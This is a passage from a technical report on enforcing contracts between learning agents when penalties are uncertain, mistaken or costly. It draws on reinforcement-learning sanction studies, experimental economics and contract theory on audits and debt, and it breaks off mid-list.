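*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language models, includes a contract and uncertain detection, but in different games. In the contract game, two players each deposit 2 and lose it if they breach. A player that breaches while the other cooperates gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as for cooperating, so any enforcement probability below 1 would make breach profitable. Detection is uncertain in an insurance game, where one player reports a loss that the other cannot see, and a disputed claim triggers an audit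 with some probability.

No published experiment appears to vary p in a contract that reinforcement learners can refuse. The available evidence on unreliable penalties comes from studies of sanctions, in which agents punish each other without a contract and so cannot avoid penalties by declining to sign. These studies therefore provide evidence about whether learners would keep a contract, but not about whether they would sign one.

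### Sanctions without contracts

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) vary the probability of punishment. They place 10,000 agents on a square grid, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 1.1 and the cooperator gets −0.1. The gain from defecting, g, is therefore 0.1 whatever the neighbour does.

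The agents use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the number of cooperators among the agent and its neighbours. After every round, the agent moves the relevant estimate 10% of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of what comes next. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but 1% of the time it picks at random.

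With probability p, set to 0.2 in most runs, a cooperator punishes the defectors around it. Each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by θ and the punisher's by k. Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated, even though defection yields a higher payoff in any single round. Agents meet the same neighbours every time and can respond to what they see, so cooperation can be worthwhile in the long run.

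When punishers lost little payoff by punishing, cooperation rose smoothly with the size of the penalty. When they lost a lot, cooperation changed abruptly. At k = 0.4, it died out with penalties of 0.60 to 0.62 but recovered to a high level with penalties of 0.63 to 0.65. A weak penalty was therefore worse than none when punishers lost a lot, since almost no agents cooperated, compared with 47% without punishment. Only cooperators lost payoff by punishing, so agents learned to avoid the loss by defecting.

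Under some settings, the outcome depended on chance. With θ = 1 and k = 0.525, one run ended in widespread cooperation and another in almost none. Cooperation declined at first in both runs. In the run where it recovered, small clusters of cooperators survived and spread because agents learned to cooperate if they saw at least two cooperators, counting themselves, and to defect otherwise.

Zhao and his co-authors then varied p, with θ fixed at 0.6, and found that more frequent punishment generally led to more cooperation. (They give k as 0.2 in the text and as 0.3 in the caption.) This agrees with the theory, but raising p in their model both improves detection and makes cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish more often. A defector with no cooperating neighbours still goes unpunished. Enforcement therefore becomes stronger as cooperation spreads, unlike enforcement by a program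 that carries out a fixed share of penalties.

#### Learning to enforce before learning to comply

When agents enforce the rules themselves, they first have to learn how. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using a simulated world where eight agents eat berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fires it.

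In one version of this world, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. When an agent eats it, the others see that agent change colour, and whoever then hits it with the beam earns 15 points instead of losing 20. Agents without the taboo never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too late for them to connect it with the berry. Agents with the taboo learned to avoid it in stages. They first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then got better at punishing those that had broken the taboo, and only then ate fewer of the forbidden berries.

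Populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79 across 15 populations). A third version also made a harmless berry taboo. The correlation there was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant, but the extra rule gave agents more practice at punishing, and they learned to avoid the real poison sooner. For a while mid-training, these populations earned more than those with only the useful rule.

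Köster and colleagues conclude that agents quickly learn to comply when punishment is prompt and certain, and learn more slowly when violations often go unpunished. They did not set the probability of punishment themselves, so this is an interpretation of the results rather than a direct test. They also guaranteed a reward for punishing violators, which real enforcers may lack. The experiment does show that the probability of punishment, p, need not be constant. If the enforcers are also learning, they enforce poorly early in training, when agents are first learning which violations go unpunished.

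#### Punishing less when it does not work

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, APC, that varies the probability of punishment by design. Each agent has a network that learns which actions by others hurt it most. The agent treats these actions as defections and punishes them, more heavily if they are more harmful, although punishing also lowers its own reward. At first it punishes every defection. The probability of punishment then falls as the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection rises.

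Fixing the probability at 1, which removes this adjustment, barely changed the collective reward when such agents trained together. In the Coin Game the reward was 24.617, compared with 24.628 with adjustment, and the differences in three other games were similarly small. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one reduced the Coin Game reward to 0.010. Recognising defections mattered far more than tuning how often to punish them, because there was little to punish once the other agents had learned to stop defecting.

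Adjustment did help against opponents programmed always to defect, because the agent stopped giving up reward to impose punishments that had no effect. But p may fall before a slow learner has learned to comply, and a strategic agent could refuse to comply in order to make p fall.

Tang and colleagues also report how large a penalty learners need in a public goods game. Five agents can each contribute 1 to a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. An agent that withholds its contribution gains 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Each of the other four can fine it, so in theory a fine just above 0.1 from each should be enough to deter withholding.

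| Fine from each of the four others | Total penalty | Total penalty divided by g | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | exactly at the theoretical threshold |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | full cooperation only if punishing costs 0.4 or less |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 | full cooperation at every cost tested, up to 1.4 |

The paper describes this as highly consistent with its theory. But in the theory, an agent expects to give up the same amount of reward to punish others whether or not it contributes, so the reward it gives up doesn't affect its decision. In training it did matter, and a penalty of twice the temptation was not always enough. Learning agents may therefore need pθ to exceed g by some margin, even when the probability of punishment starts at 1.

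### What rare penalties do to learning

A rare penalty also takes longer to estimate than a frequent one with the same average. Suppose the contract in the prisoner's dilemma keeps the expected penalty pθ at 1.5 while p falls, and that the partner always complies. A breach then loses the agent 0.5 on average, whatever the value of p. To be reasonably sure of this, the agent needs its average result to be about two standard errors below zero, which takes roughly 36(1 − p)/p breaches.

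| p | θ | Average number of breaches up to the first penalty | Chance that 50 breaches in a row go unpunished | Breaches needed to be reasonably sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | almost 0 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.001% | 144 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 20 | 8% | 684 |

#### Value estimates and exploration

Suppose a Q-learner has the same learning rate as those of Zhao and colleagues, considers only the current round, and starts out indifferent between breaching and complying. Each unpunished breach moves its estimate of the advantage of breaching 10% of the way towards 1, so after 20 breaches the estimate is 0.88. If the next breach brings a penalty of 30, the estimate drops to about −2.1. The true value is −0.5, which the agent far overestimates before the penalty and far underestimates after it.

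From then on the agent complies, except when it picks an action at random. If 1% of its choices are random and half of those are breaches, it breaches about once in 200 rounds. Its estimate would become positive again after 11 unpunished breaches, or about 2,200 rounds, and it would then breach until the next penalty. Over a long period it complies most of the time, with occasional runs of breaches that last about 20 rounds on average.

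The same process can make an agent comply even when breach is the better choice on average. If θ is 15 instead of 30, the expected penalty is only 0.75, and each breach gains 0.25 on average. But one penalty after 20 unpunished breaches pushes the estimated value of breach down to about −0.6, and the agent then complies for around 1,000 rounds before it breaches regularly again. In theory, agents switch sharply from breach to compliance at pθ = g, but a learner like this one sometimes breaches above that threshold and often complies below it.

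An agent's mistaken beliefs about breach tend to last longer when they favor compliance. If it wrongly expects to gain from breaching, it will keep doing so until a penalty corrects it. But an agent that wrongly expects to lose will stop breaching, so it collects little evidence of its mistake.

Training on many copies of a world at once makes rare penalties less of an obstacle to learning. Köster and his co-authors ran 64 copies, so an agent that breached in all of them would meet about three penalties per step at p = 0.05 and reach its 684 breaches after 11 steps. Rarity matters most for an agent that learns from one interaction at a time, as it might after deployment. Programmers often clip extreme rewards to keep training stable, which can weaken a penalty. If a program caps every loss at 5, a penalty of 30 with p = 0.05 deters no more than a guaranteed penalty of 0.25, and the agent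 breaches.

Paying penalties to the other agent adds more noise. While both agents still breach, each sometimes receives 30 because the enforcer caught the other. The recipient was also breaching, so it attributes the payment to its own breach. If it had correctly valued breaching at −2, one such payment would raise its estimate to 1, above the −1 it could earn under mutual cooperation. Destroying the penalty instead avoids this problem but brings back the early bias against signing.

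#### The decision to sign

Before the agents have learned to comply, a contract with p = 0.05 and θ = 30 gives each of them −2 per round on average, the same as no contract. But in any one round, an agent has an almost 5% chance of losing 30 and an equal chance of gaining 30. The benefit it is supposed to discover is only 1 per round once both comply.

An agent that suffers such a loss early on may decide that signing is a mistake. If it then refuses every contract, it never gets the experience that could correct this belief. An agent that was lucky early on keeps signing until it suffers a loss, so excessive optimism gets corrected while excessive caution lasts. This asymmetry helps compliance but discourages signing. Since both parties have to agree, one overcautious agent is enough to prevent a contract.

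Forced offers let an agent keep learning about enforcement even if it never signs voluntarily. If they put a contract into effect at least a quarter of the time, an agent that breached every contract would complete its 684 breaches within about 2,700 opportunities to sign. MOCA could also let agents keep learning about enforcement if the enforcer's failures already occur in the first phase. If the failures began only in the second phase, when behaviour is already frozen, they could change which contracts the agents accept but not how well the agents keep them. After deployment there may be nobody to force an offer, and an agent that is still learning could give up on contracts after a single large penalty.

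## What happens when the enforcer penalises the wrong party?

An enforcer may also penalise an agent that kept its contract, for instance because a sensor misread an action or because a language model, used as a judge, misinterpreted the terms. In the prisoner's dilemma with a wrongful penalty rate of q, an agent that complies expects to lose qθ. An agent that breaches gains g and expects to lose pθ. Complying is therefore the better choice if

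(p − q)θ ≥ g.

When θ = 1.5 and p = 0.9, breaching at q = 0.1 raises the expected penalty by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. This exceeds the temptation of 1, so both agents cooperate. At q = 0.3, breaching raises the expected penalty by only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so both defect, even though the enforcer still catches nine breaches in ten. Cooperation ends when q passes 0.23.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, give the same condition for a person deciding whether to steal, and credit it to Png (1986). Deterrence depends only on the difference between p and q, so one more wrongful penalty per hundred compliers weakens it exactly as much as one more missed breach per hundred breaches.

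### Where the penalty goes

If the penalty goes to the other party, two compliant agents each pay and receive qθ on average, so the wrongful penalties cancel. The contract then has the same expected payoffs as a perfectly enforced one with a penalty of (p − q)θ, and a large enough θ restores the whole cooperative gain for any q below p.

If the penalty is destroyed, the agents recover none of it. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, deterrence requires a penalty θ of about 1.67, and each complier loses 0.5 on average. Each agent therefore ends up with −1.5 instead of −1, losing half the gain from cooperation.

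| q (with p = 0.9) | Smallest θ that deters | Average loss per complier if penalties are destroyed | Gain kept if destroyed | Gain kept if transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 88% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

When penalties are destroyed, making them more severe than necessary also reduces the gain once q is above zero. At q = 0.3, doubling θ from 1.67 to 3.33 eliminates the entire gain. If an enforcer imposed the optimality theorem's penalty of 100 times R_max after one compliant step in a hundred and destroyed the amount collected, each agent would lose R_max per step on average, which is the most it could earn per step.

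Transfers cancel out only if the enforcer errs equally often about both agents. With θ = 1.67, an agent facing q = 0.3 loses a net 0.33 per round to a partner facing q = 0.1. Where the enforcer relies on the parties' reports, each party can also gain by falsely accusing the other, because the penalty is paid to the accuser. If false accusations raise q from 0.1 to 0.3, the contract with θ = 1.5 fails.

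Lando (2006), whose objection Rizzolli and Stanca report, argued that wrongful penalties do not weaken deterrence in cases of mistaken identity, where the enforcer blames the wrong person for a breach that really happened. An agent can be blamed for someone else's breach whether or not it also breaches, so the risk gives it no reason to breach. But mistaken identity still lets some guilty agents escape. Suppose the enforcer notices every breach and blames the wrong agent 20% of the time. If the penalty is destroyed, an agent that breaches under θ = 1.5 against a complying partner would expect to lose 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so it complies. If the penalty is transferred, the agent would also collect 1.5 from its innocent partner 20% of the time, which lowers its expected loss to 0.9, so it breaches. Destroying the penalty works better here because it deters breach, and no penalty is imposed while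 both agents comply.

### Risk aversion and refusal to sign

Rizzolli and Stanca prove that for anyone averse to risk, wrongful penalties weaken deterrence more than missed breaches do. An agent that complied has given up the gain from breaching, so it is poorer than one that breached and suffers more from losing the same amount.

For the risk-averse agent with utility −e^(−x), one percentage point of wrongful penalties weakens deterrence as much as 2.7 points of missed breaches. Risk aversion strengthens deterrence when q, the probability of a wrongful penalty, is zero. But with a penalty of θ = 1.5 and a probability p = 0.9 that a breach is penalised, this agent stops complying once q exceeds 0.15, compared with 0.23 for a risk-neutral agent.

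A risk-averse agent may also refuse to sign. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, it complies only if the penalty is at least about 3.06. Even if penalties are transferred, signing a contract with that penalty is as bad for the agent as a certain payoff of −2.62, while refusing gives it −2. As the table shows, risk-neutral agents would refuse only if penalties were destroyed and q exceeded half of p.

Learning agents have a further reason to reject such contracts. When penalties are destroyed and p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and θ = 1.67, two agents that comply perfectly earn −1.5 each, no more than two that act at random without a contract. An agent that compares the contract with its early rounds of unsigned play therefore sees no gain from signing. Signing becomes advantageous only after unsigned play has declined to mutual defection.

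Wrongful penalties also make it harder to learn that compliance is better. With a penalty of θ = 2 in this example, complying is better by 0.2 on average, but an agent needs about 120 rounds of each action to be reasonably sure of it. With no wrongful penalties (q = 0) and θ = 1.33, the average advantage is the same, and 16 rounds of each action are enough.

#### Experiments with automatic fines

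Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory with 192 students in Milan. Each decided whether to take 10 euros from another participant, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. In the first study, 29% stole when fines were always correct. When half of all thefts went unpunished, 81% stole, and when half of those who did not steal were fined, 87% stole.

In the second study, where each student made a single decision, the figures were 75% with missed thefts and 92% with wrongful fines. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed the students' starting money so that the two errors had the same effect on expected utility. Risk aversion was enough to explain the difference, without assuming that students especially resented wrongful fines.

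In *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) initially found that wrongful fines harmed cooperation as much as missed ones. In their experiment, 390 students in Copenhagen played a public goods game in groups of five. Each had 20 points, and a program fined them 60% or 80% of whatever they kept. With an 80% fine and no errors, the average contribution was 17.3 points. Error rates of 25% or 50% reduced contributions.

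The students still preferred missed fines to wrongful ones, and could pay to have their group face one error instead of the other. Fines went to the experimenters, so the group lost those points. A 25% risk of a wrongful 16-point fine takes 4 points from a contributor on average, and the amounts students were willing to pay matched losses of this kind. In a questionnaire, 58% rated a wrongful fine unfair or very unfair, against 45% for a missed one, but this did not lead the students to pay more than the lost income justified.

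### When the evidence is noisy

So far p and q have been separate numbers, but an enforcer that must judge conduct from a noisy signal cannot choose them separately. For example, an enforcer might see only a score that averages 0 after compliance and 1 after a breach, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. It penalises any agent whose score exceeds a cut-off.

| Cut-off | p | q | Smallest θ that deters | Gain kept if penalties are destroyed |
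|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 4.1 | 72% |
| 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 16.5 | 90% |

A stricter standard of evidence with a heavier penalty wastes less, but learners would take longer to notice the penalty because it would be so rare. No cut-off reduces q to zero or makes a penalty of 1.5 sufficient. When penalties are transferred, nothing is wasted, so the lowest cut-off in the table is best because it needs the smallest penalty.

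Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how such noise affects a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all raise output to the level of ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict it again.

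A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance at the margin, and no firm overproduces. Price wars still break out when demand is weak. Every firm knows that nobody cheated, because each can work out that cheating did not pay. They carry out the punishment anyway, because overproduction would become profitable if they did not respond to low prices. While the others are competing, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

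The firms cannot direct the penalty at a suspect, because a low price hurts all of them. They also cannot pay it to an injured party, so the cartel as a whole loses the profit, although its customers benefit. In an example from Green and Porter, with numbers close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, there is a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms would spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though all of them complied. They can reduce this waste by asking less of each other. The best agreement gives up some profit in normal times in exchange for fewer and shorter price wars.

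### People who punish each other

#### Wrong records

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), the participants themselves decided whether to punish. The experiment put 339 students in Sydney into groups of three for 50 rounds. Each round, a participant either kept 20 points or contributed them, which gave each of the three members 10 points. Keeping the points therefore earned a participant 10 more than contributing them, so the temptation g was 10. In half the treatments, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the group's records as a refusal, while actual refusals always appeared correctly.

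Participants could then spend points to punish each other. Each point spent took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment. Each participant would earn 20 points per round if nobody contributed and 30 if everybody did.

| Average net profit per round | Correct records | Some contributions misrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular punishment | 23.66 | 19.10 |
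| Strong punishment | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With wrong records, regular punishment left participants with less than they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed or punished. It did raise the average contribution, from 4.0 points to 9.6, which was worth 2.8 points per person. But the punishments took about 5.8 points per person, counting what the punishers spent. (A direct comparison of groups did not find the drop from 22.02 to 19.10 significant, while a regression using all six treatments did.)

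If participants had punished every recorded refusal, a penalty of about 11 would have satisfied the condition with q = 0.1. Under regular punishment, a recorded refusal led to an average loss of only 6.7. Participants punished often enough to waste a lot of money but too lightly to make contributing profitable for a selfish player. Under strong punishment, the average loss was 10, and contributions rose to 16.0.

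Punished contributors also became less likely to contribute in the next round. Even those whose contribution was missing from the records reacted this way, though less strongly.

#### Penalties of random strength

Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021), in *The cost of noise*, kept the records correct and randomised the size of the penalty. Their 320 online participants played a public goods game in groups of four, for 20 rounds that counted. Each player could contribute up to 10 units, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Everyone then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. In the control condition, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the player punished. In the other conditions, it took a random amount averaging 3, with a range of 2 to 4, 1 to 5 or 0 to 6.

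| | Always 3 | Between 0 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Players who contributed at least 8 units | 62% | 31% |
| Chance of punishing at least one other player | 35% | 53% |
| Spent on punishing those who contributed more than the punisher | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Random penalty sizes alone should not matter to risk-neutral players, because they change neither p, q nor the average θ. The participants changed q themselves by punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher. The amount of randomness was no longer significantly associated with contributions once the analysis accounted for who punished whom. Salahshour and his co-authors suggest that undeserved losses provoke spite, which leads to more punishment, but they did not design the experiment to test this. A program that follows fixed rules does not retaliate, so random penalty sizes should do much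 less damage to an automatically enforced contract.

Changing who decides on punishment can help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), cooperation and payoffs were higher when groups voted on whom to punish than when individuals punished on their own, even with imperfect records, mainly because majorities rarely punished contributors. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016), only one group member could punish. This ended the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation.

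### When noise helps

*Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, agents can defect, contribute to a common pool, or contribute and also monitor others. The expected penalty for defecting grows with the share of monitors. With enough monitors, agents do better by contributing than by defecting, and the institution sustains itself. But when nearly everyone defects, nobody has a reason to join.

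The researchers then made agents misjudge the expected penalty by multiplying it by a random factor for each agent. The factor ranged from 0.25 to 4 in one version and from 0.125 to 8 in another, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely. The institution now needed fewer initial supporters to become established, and fewer still with the wider range.

Anagnou and his co-authors call this noise unbiased, but it is unbiased only for the median agent. If the factors are spread evenly below 1 and evenly above it, the average factor in the narrower range is about 1.56, so agents overestimate the penalty by more than half on average. In the same model, making every agent overestimate the penalty by 50% also helped the institution to form. When the noise instead added or subtracted an amount from a fixed range, the population shifted unpredictably between cooperation and defection.

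In the prisoner's dilemma, noisy perception of the expected penalty can raise or lower compliance. If the true expected penalty is 0.6 and each agent perceives either half or double that, half of them perceive 1.2 and comply, whereas none would have complied with accurate information. If the true value is 1.2, half of them perceive 0.6 and breach, whereas all would have complied with accurate information. Misperception helps when enforcement is too weak to deter anyone, as it is when an institution has yet to form.

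Anagnou and colleagues point out that the noise in their model affects what agents expect, while the noise in the experiment of Salahshour and colleagues affects the penalties that people receive. In the model, monitors penalise only defectors, so q stays at zero however wrong the agents' expectations are. Agents can then comply because they fear an exaggerated penalty, without anyone losing anything. In the human experiments, contributors lost money, and some stopped contributing or punished others in return.

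## What happens when enforcement has to be paid for?

So far, this report has treated enforcement as free. In practice, the parties may have to pay to set up the contract, to check whether the other side complied, or to bring in the enforcer after a breach. The set-up cost is paid before anyone acts, so it can discourage the parties from signing but cannot weaken the threat of enforcement once they have signed. The other two costs come later, when the party that has to pay may prefer not to check or not to bring in the enforcer.

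### Setting up the contract and calling in the enforcer

Suppose the contract in the prisoner's dilemma has perfect enforcement but costs ε to set up. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 more than mutual defection. A party that pays the whole cost therefore signs only if ε is below 1, while two parties that split it sign as long as ε is below 2, the entire cooperative gain. After signing, the money is gone whatever they do, and compliance depends on θ and g as before. (Spending more at this stage may also buy better enforcement. In Kvaløy and Olsen (2012), *Incentive provision when contracting is costly*, it determines the probability that a court enforces the contract.)

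Now suppose that set-up is free and each agent sees what the other does, but the victim of a breach must pay k to have the penalty θ collected. With θ = 1.5 and k = 0.3, the victim gains 1.2 by paying. The threat is therefore credible, so nobody breaches and nobody pays k. But if the contract destroys the penalty instead of transferring it, the victim would spend 0.3 and receive nothing, so it would never call in the enforcer and both agents would defect.

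An agent that has breached can also offer to settle. The victim would net θ − k from enforcement, so it accepts anything above that amount. If the breaching agent can make a final offer, a breach costs it only about θ − k, and deterrence requires θ − k ≥ g. At k = 0.3 this still holds, since 1.2 exceeds 1. At k = 0.6 the victim would still call in the enforcer without a settlement, but the breaching agent can settle for about 0.9 and keep a profit of about 0.1. Making the losing side pay k removes that profit, because the victim can then collect the full 1.5 and has no reason to accept less.

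That rule works only if the loser has enough left to pay. *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement* (Lacker, 1989) models a debtor with a varying income and a creditor who can call in a court-like "facility", which follows instructions the two recorded in advance and must recover its costs from them. When the creditor can see the debtor's income, any promised payment is credible as long as it leaves the debtor with enough to cover the cost of enforcement. With an income of 10 and an enforcement cost of 1, the debtor can credibly promise 9 but not 9.5. If it promised 9.5 and paid 9.2, it would have 0.8 left, and the creditor would have to add 0.2 of its own to have the contract enforced. Enforcement costs therefore limit what people can credibly promise, even though nobody calls in the facility in equilibrium.

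### Paying to check

The threat is harder to sustain if a breach can be seen only by checking for it. Suppose one agent, the checker, is certain to cooperate, perhaps because a mask prevents it from defecting. The other agent gains 1 by breaching. The checker can pay k = 0.3 to find out what the other agent did, and collects θ = 1.5 if it finds a breach.

Neither agent can act predictably in equilibrium. If the checker always checked, the other agent would always comply, and the checks would be a waste of money. If it never checked, the other agent would always breach, and a check would earn 1.5 for 0.3. So both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

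- The checker is indifferent when the breach rate times θ equals k. The breach rate is k/θ = 0.3/1.5, or 20%.
- The other agent is indifferent when the checking rate times θ equals g. The checking rate is g/θ = 1/1.5, or two thirds.

Each agent's behaviour thus depends on the other's payoffs. A stronger temptation leads to more checks but no more breaches. If g rises to 1.2, the checker checks 80% of the time and the other agent still breaches 20% of the time. Halving the cost of a check halves the breach rate but leaves the checking rate unchanged.

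The checks cost 0.2 per contract on average. A breach takes 2 from the checker and gives 1 to the other agent, a net loss of 1, so a 20% breach rate loses another 0.2 per contract. The total loss is 0.4 of the cooperative gain of 2. The other agent is indifferent between complying and breaching, so it earns what it would by always complying, and the checker bears the whole loss.

If the checker could commit in advance to checking at a rate slightly above two thirds, the other agent would never breach, and the only loss would be the 0.2 spent on checks. But every check would then find nothing, and the checker could save 0.3 each time by skipping it. A program can commit if the other party can verify its code and random draws, but a firm that decides case by case will find it harder to commit.

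| Penalty θ | Can the checker commit? | Checking rate | Breach rate | Spent on checks | Lost through breaches | Cooperative gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 67% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 67% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | No | 33% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | Yes | 33% | 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 95% |

Doubling θ halves every loss, so a checker that cannot commit does as well with a penalty of 3 as a committed one does with 1.5. This is Becker's argument for severe penalties, and it is limited in the same ways, such as when an agent cannot pay the penalty.

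A committed checker loses nothing if the penalty is destroyed, since no breach occurs. But an uncommitted checker would then have no reason to check, and the other agent would always breach.

Learning agents may never settle at these rates. When breaches are rare, the checker learns not to pay for checks. The other agent then learns to breach, which makes checking worthwhile again, and the two agents' behavior can keep cycling around the equilibrium.

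A party that cannot commit may be able to hand the decision to someone with other incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) analyses a government that audits taxpayers. If the government delegates audits to a manager whose pay is a simple function of publicly observable totals, it can do as well as a government that could fully commit to an audit policy. It cannot do as well by keeping control and committing itself to the same totals.

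### Fixed checks and random checks

Early research on loans and insurance assumed that the parties were bound by their contracts. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, one party has an uncertain income that only it can see, unless it pays to have the amount verified. The two parties would like to share the risk by making the payment smaller in bad years. But without verification the payment must be the same every year, because the party with the income would otherwise report whichever income required the smallest payment.

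Townsend found that when a fixed rule determines when verification happens, the best contract resembles a debt. For a fixed verification cost, his proof assumes that the other party is risk-neutral. If the party's income is above a certain level, it pays a fixed sum without verification. Below that level, it asks for verification and pays less. The reduced payment plus the verification cost must be less than the fixed sum, or the party would not ask. For a company, the fixed sum is the promised return on a bond, and verification is the audit that follows a default.

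Under this rule, the lender audits every report of a bad year, but fewer audits would be enough to keep firms honest. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a good year and owes its lender 5, and earns 4 in a bad year and owes 2. The lender pays for audits, and a firm caught lying loses everything. In a good year, an honest firm keeps 5. A firm that falsely claims a bad year pays only 2 and keeps 8, unless the lender audits it. If the lender audits a fraction π of such claims, lying yields 8(1 − π) on average, which is no better than honesty once π reaches 3/8. The lender can therefore leave five in eight claims unaudited without giving a risk-neutral firm a reason to lie.

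Townsend gave a proof of this kind and said that it limited the force of his results on debt. He also noted that if a firm's dread of losing everything has no limit, the audit rate can come arbitrarily close to zero. According to Villamil's lecture notes, *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* (2005), Mookherjee and Png (1989) argued that simple debt is no longer optimal in this kind of model once lenders can audit at random.

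Lacker reports that in their model, a party with a given income is better off if audited than if not. This bonus for being audited encourages honesty because only an honest party can collect it, whereas a low payment without an audit benefits liars too. In the example, suppose a firm that reports a bad year pays 1 if an audit confirms the report and 2.5 if there is no audit. At an audit rate of 1/3, an honest firm still pays 2 on average in a bad year. A lying firm keeps 7.5 two thirds of the time, which averages 5, so it gains nothing by lying. The bonus lowers the necessary audit rate from 3/8 to 1/3.

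The lender has to pay for audits that never uncover a lie, and then give the firm a discount. If it could decide whether to audit after hearing the firm's report, it would not audit. Random audits therefore save money only if the lender can commit to carrying them out.

### When enforcement is itself a decision

Lacker also considered a creditor that sees only the payment, not the debtor's income. The creditor infers what it can from the payment and then decides whether to call in the facility. It must expect to gain by doing so, so the debtor must lose, on average, at least the cost of enforcement. In Mookherjee and Png's contract, by contrast, audited parties receive a bonus. If neither side randomises, the best contract is again a debt, but Lacker could not rule out a better random arrangement.

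Krasa and Villamil (2000) added a chance to renegotiate. In Villamil's description of the model, an investor funds an entrepreneur's project, and only the entrepreneur sees how it turns out. The entrepreneur makes a voluntary payment, which it cannot take back. The investor uses the payment to revise its beliefs about the outcome, then decides whether to go to court for more. Court costs both sides money, and the entrepreneur can hide some of its assets from the court. Before the investor decides, the two may agree to a higher payment or change what the court will enforce.

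Renegotiation undermines random threats. Suppose the contract calls for the investor to go to court half the time after a low payment. After making such a payment, the entrepreneur can offer a little more in return for the investor going to court less often or not at all. Both save on court costs. They foresee this when they sign, so the original threat loses credibility. A debt contract is less vulnerable because the entrepreneur makes the same payment after every good outcome, so the investor learns little about how good the outcome was and the two have little new information on which to base a new deal.

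Krasa and Villamil prove that simple debt, always enforced after a default, is then the best contract even if the parties are free to randomise. This requires that enforcement leave the entrepreneur with a little money, and that the investor's average recovery, after costs, exceed the project's worst possible outcome. If the parties can fully commit to their first agreement, random enforcement can again be better.

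| Model | What the parties can commit to | Best contract |
|---|---|---|
| Townsend, main model | The contract, including a fixed rule for checks | Debt, with a check after every low income |
| Mookherjee and Png | The contract, including random checks | Random checks, with a bonus for honest parties |
| Lacker, hidden income | Only the facility's instructions; the creditor decides whether to call it in | Debt if neither side randomises, otherwise unsettled |
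| Krasa and Villamil, limited commitment | Very little; they can revise the contract before enforcement | Debt, with certain enforcement after default |
| Krasa and Villamil, full commitment | The original contract | Random enforcement, under certain conditions |

For contracts between programs, the saving from random checks therefore depends on whether the parties can cancel them. An automatic enforcer that checks at random gives the parties the commitment that Mookherjee and Png assume. If the parties can agree to stop it, they are closer to Krasa and Villamil's investor and entrepreneur.

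### Contracts that spread by imitation

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies which strategies spread when members of a population tend to copy those who earn more. It does not assume that players foresee the consequences of signing. Players meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. In the paper's numerical example, every payoff is 2 higher than in the game used here, so the temptation g is still 1 and each player still gains 1 from mutual cooperation.

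Some players are proposers. A proposer offers a contract, pays the set-up cost ε and cooperates if the other player accepts. If the other player refuses, the two do not play, and both get the payoff of mutual defection. A player that accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation θ. When two proposers meet, each pays the set-up cost half the time.

The proposers compete with four other types:

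- cooperators, who accept contracts and always cooperate
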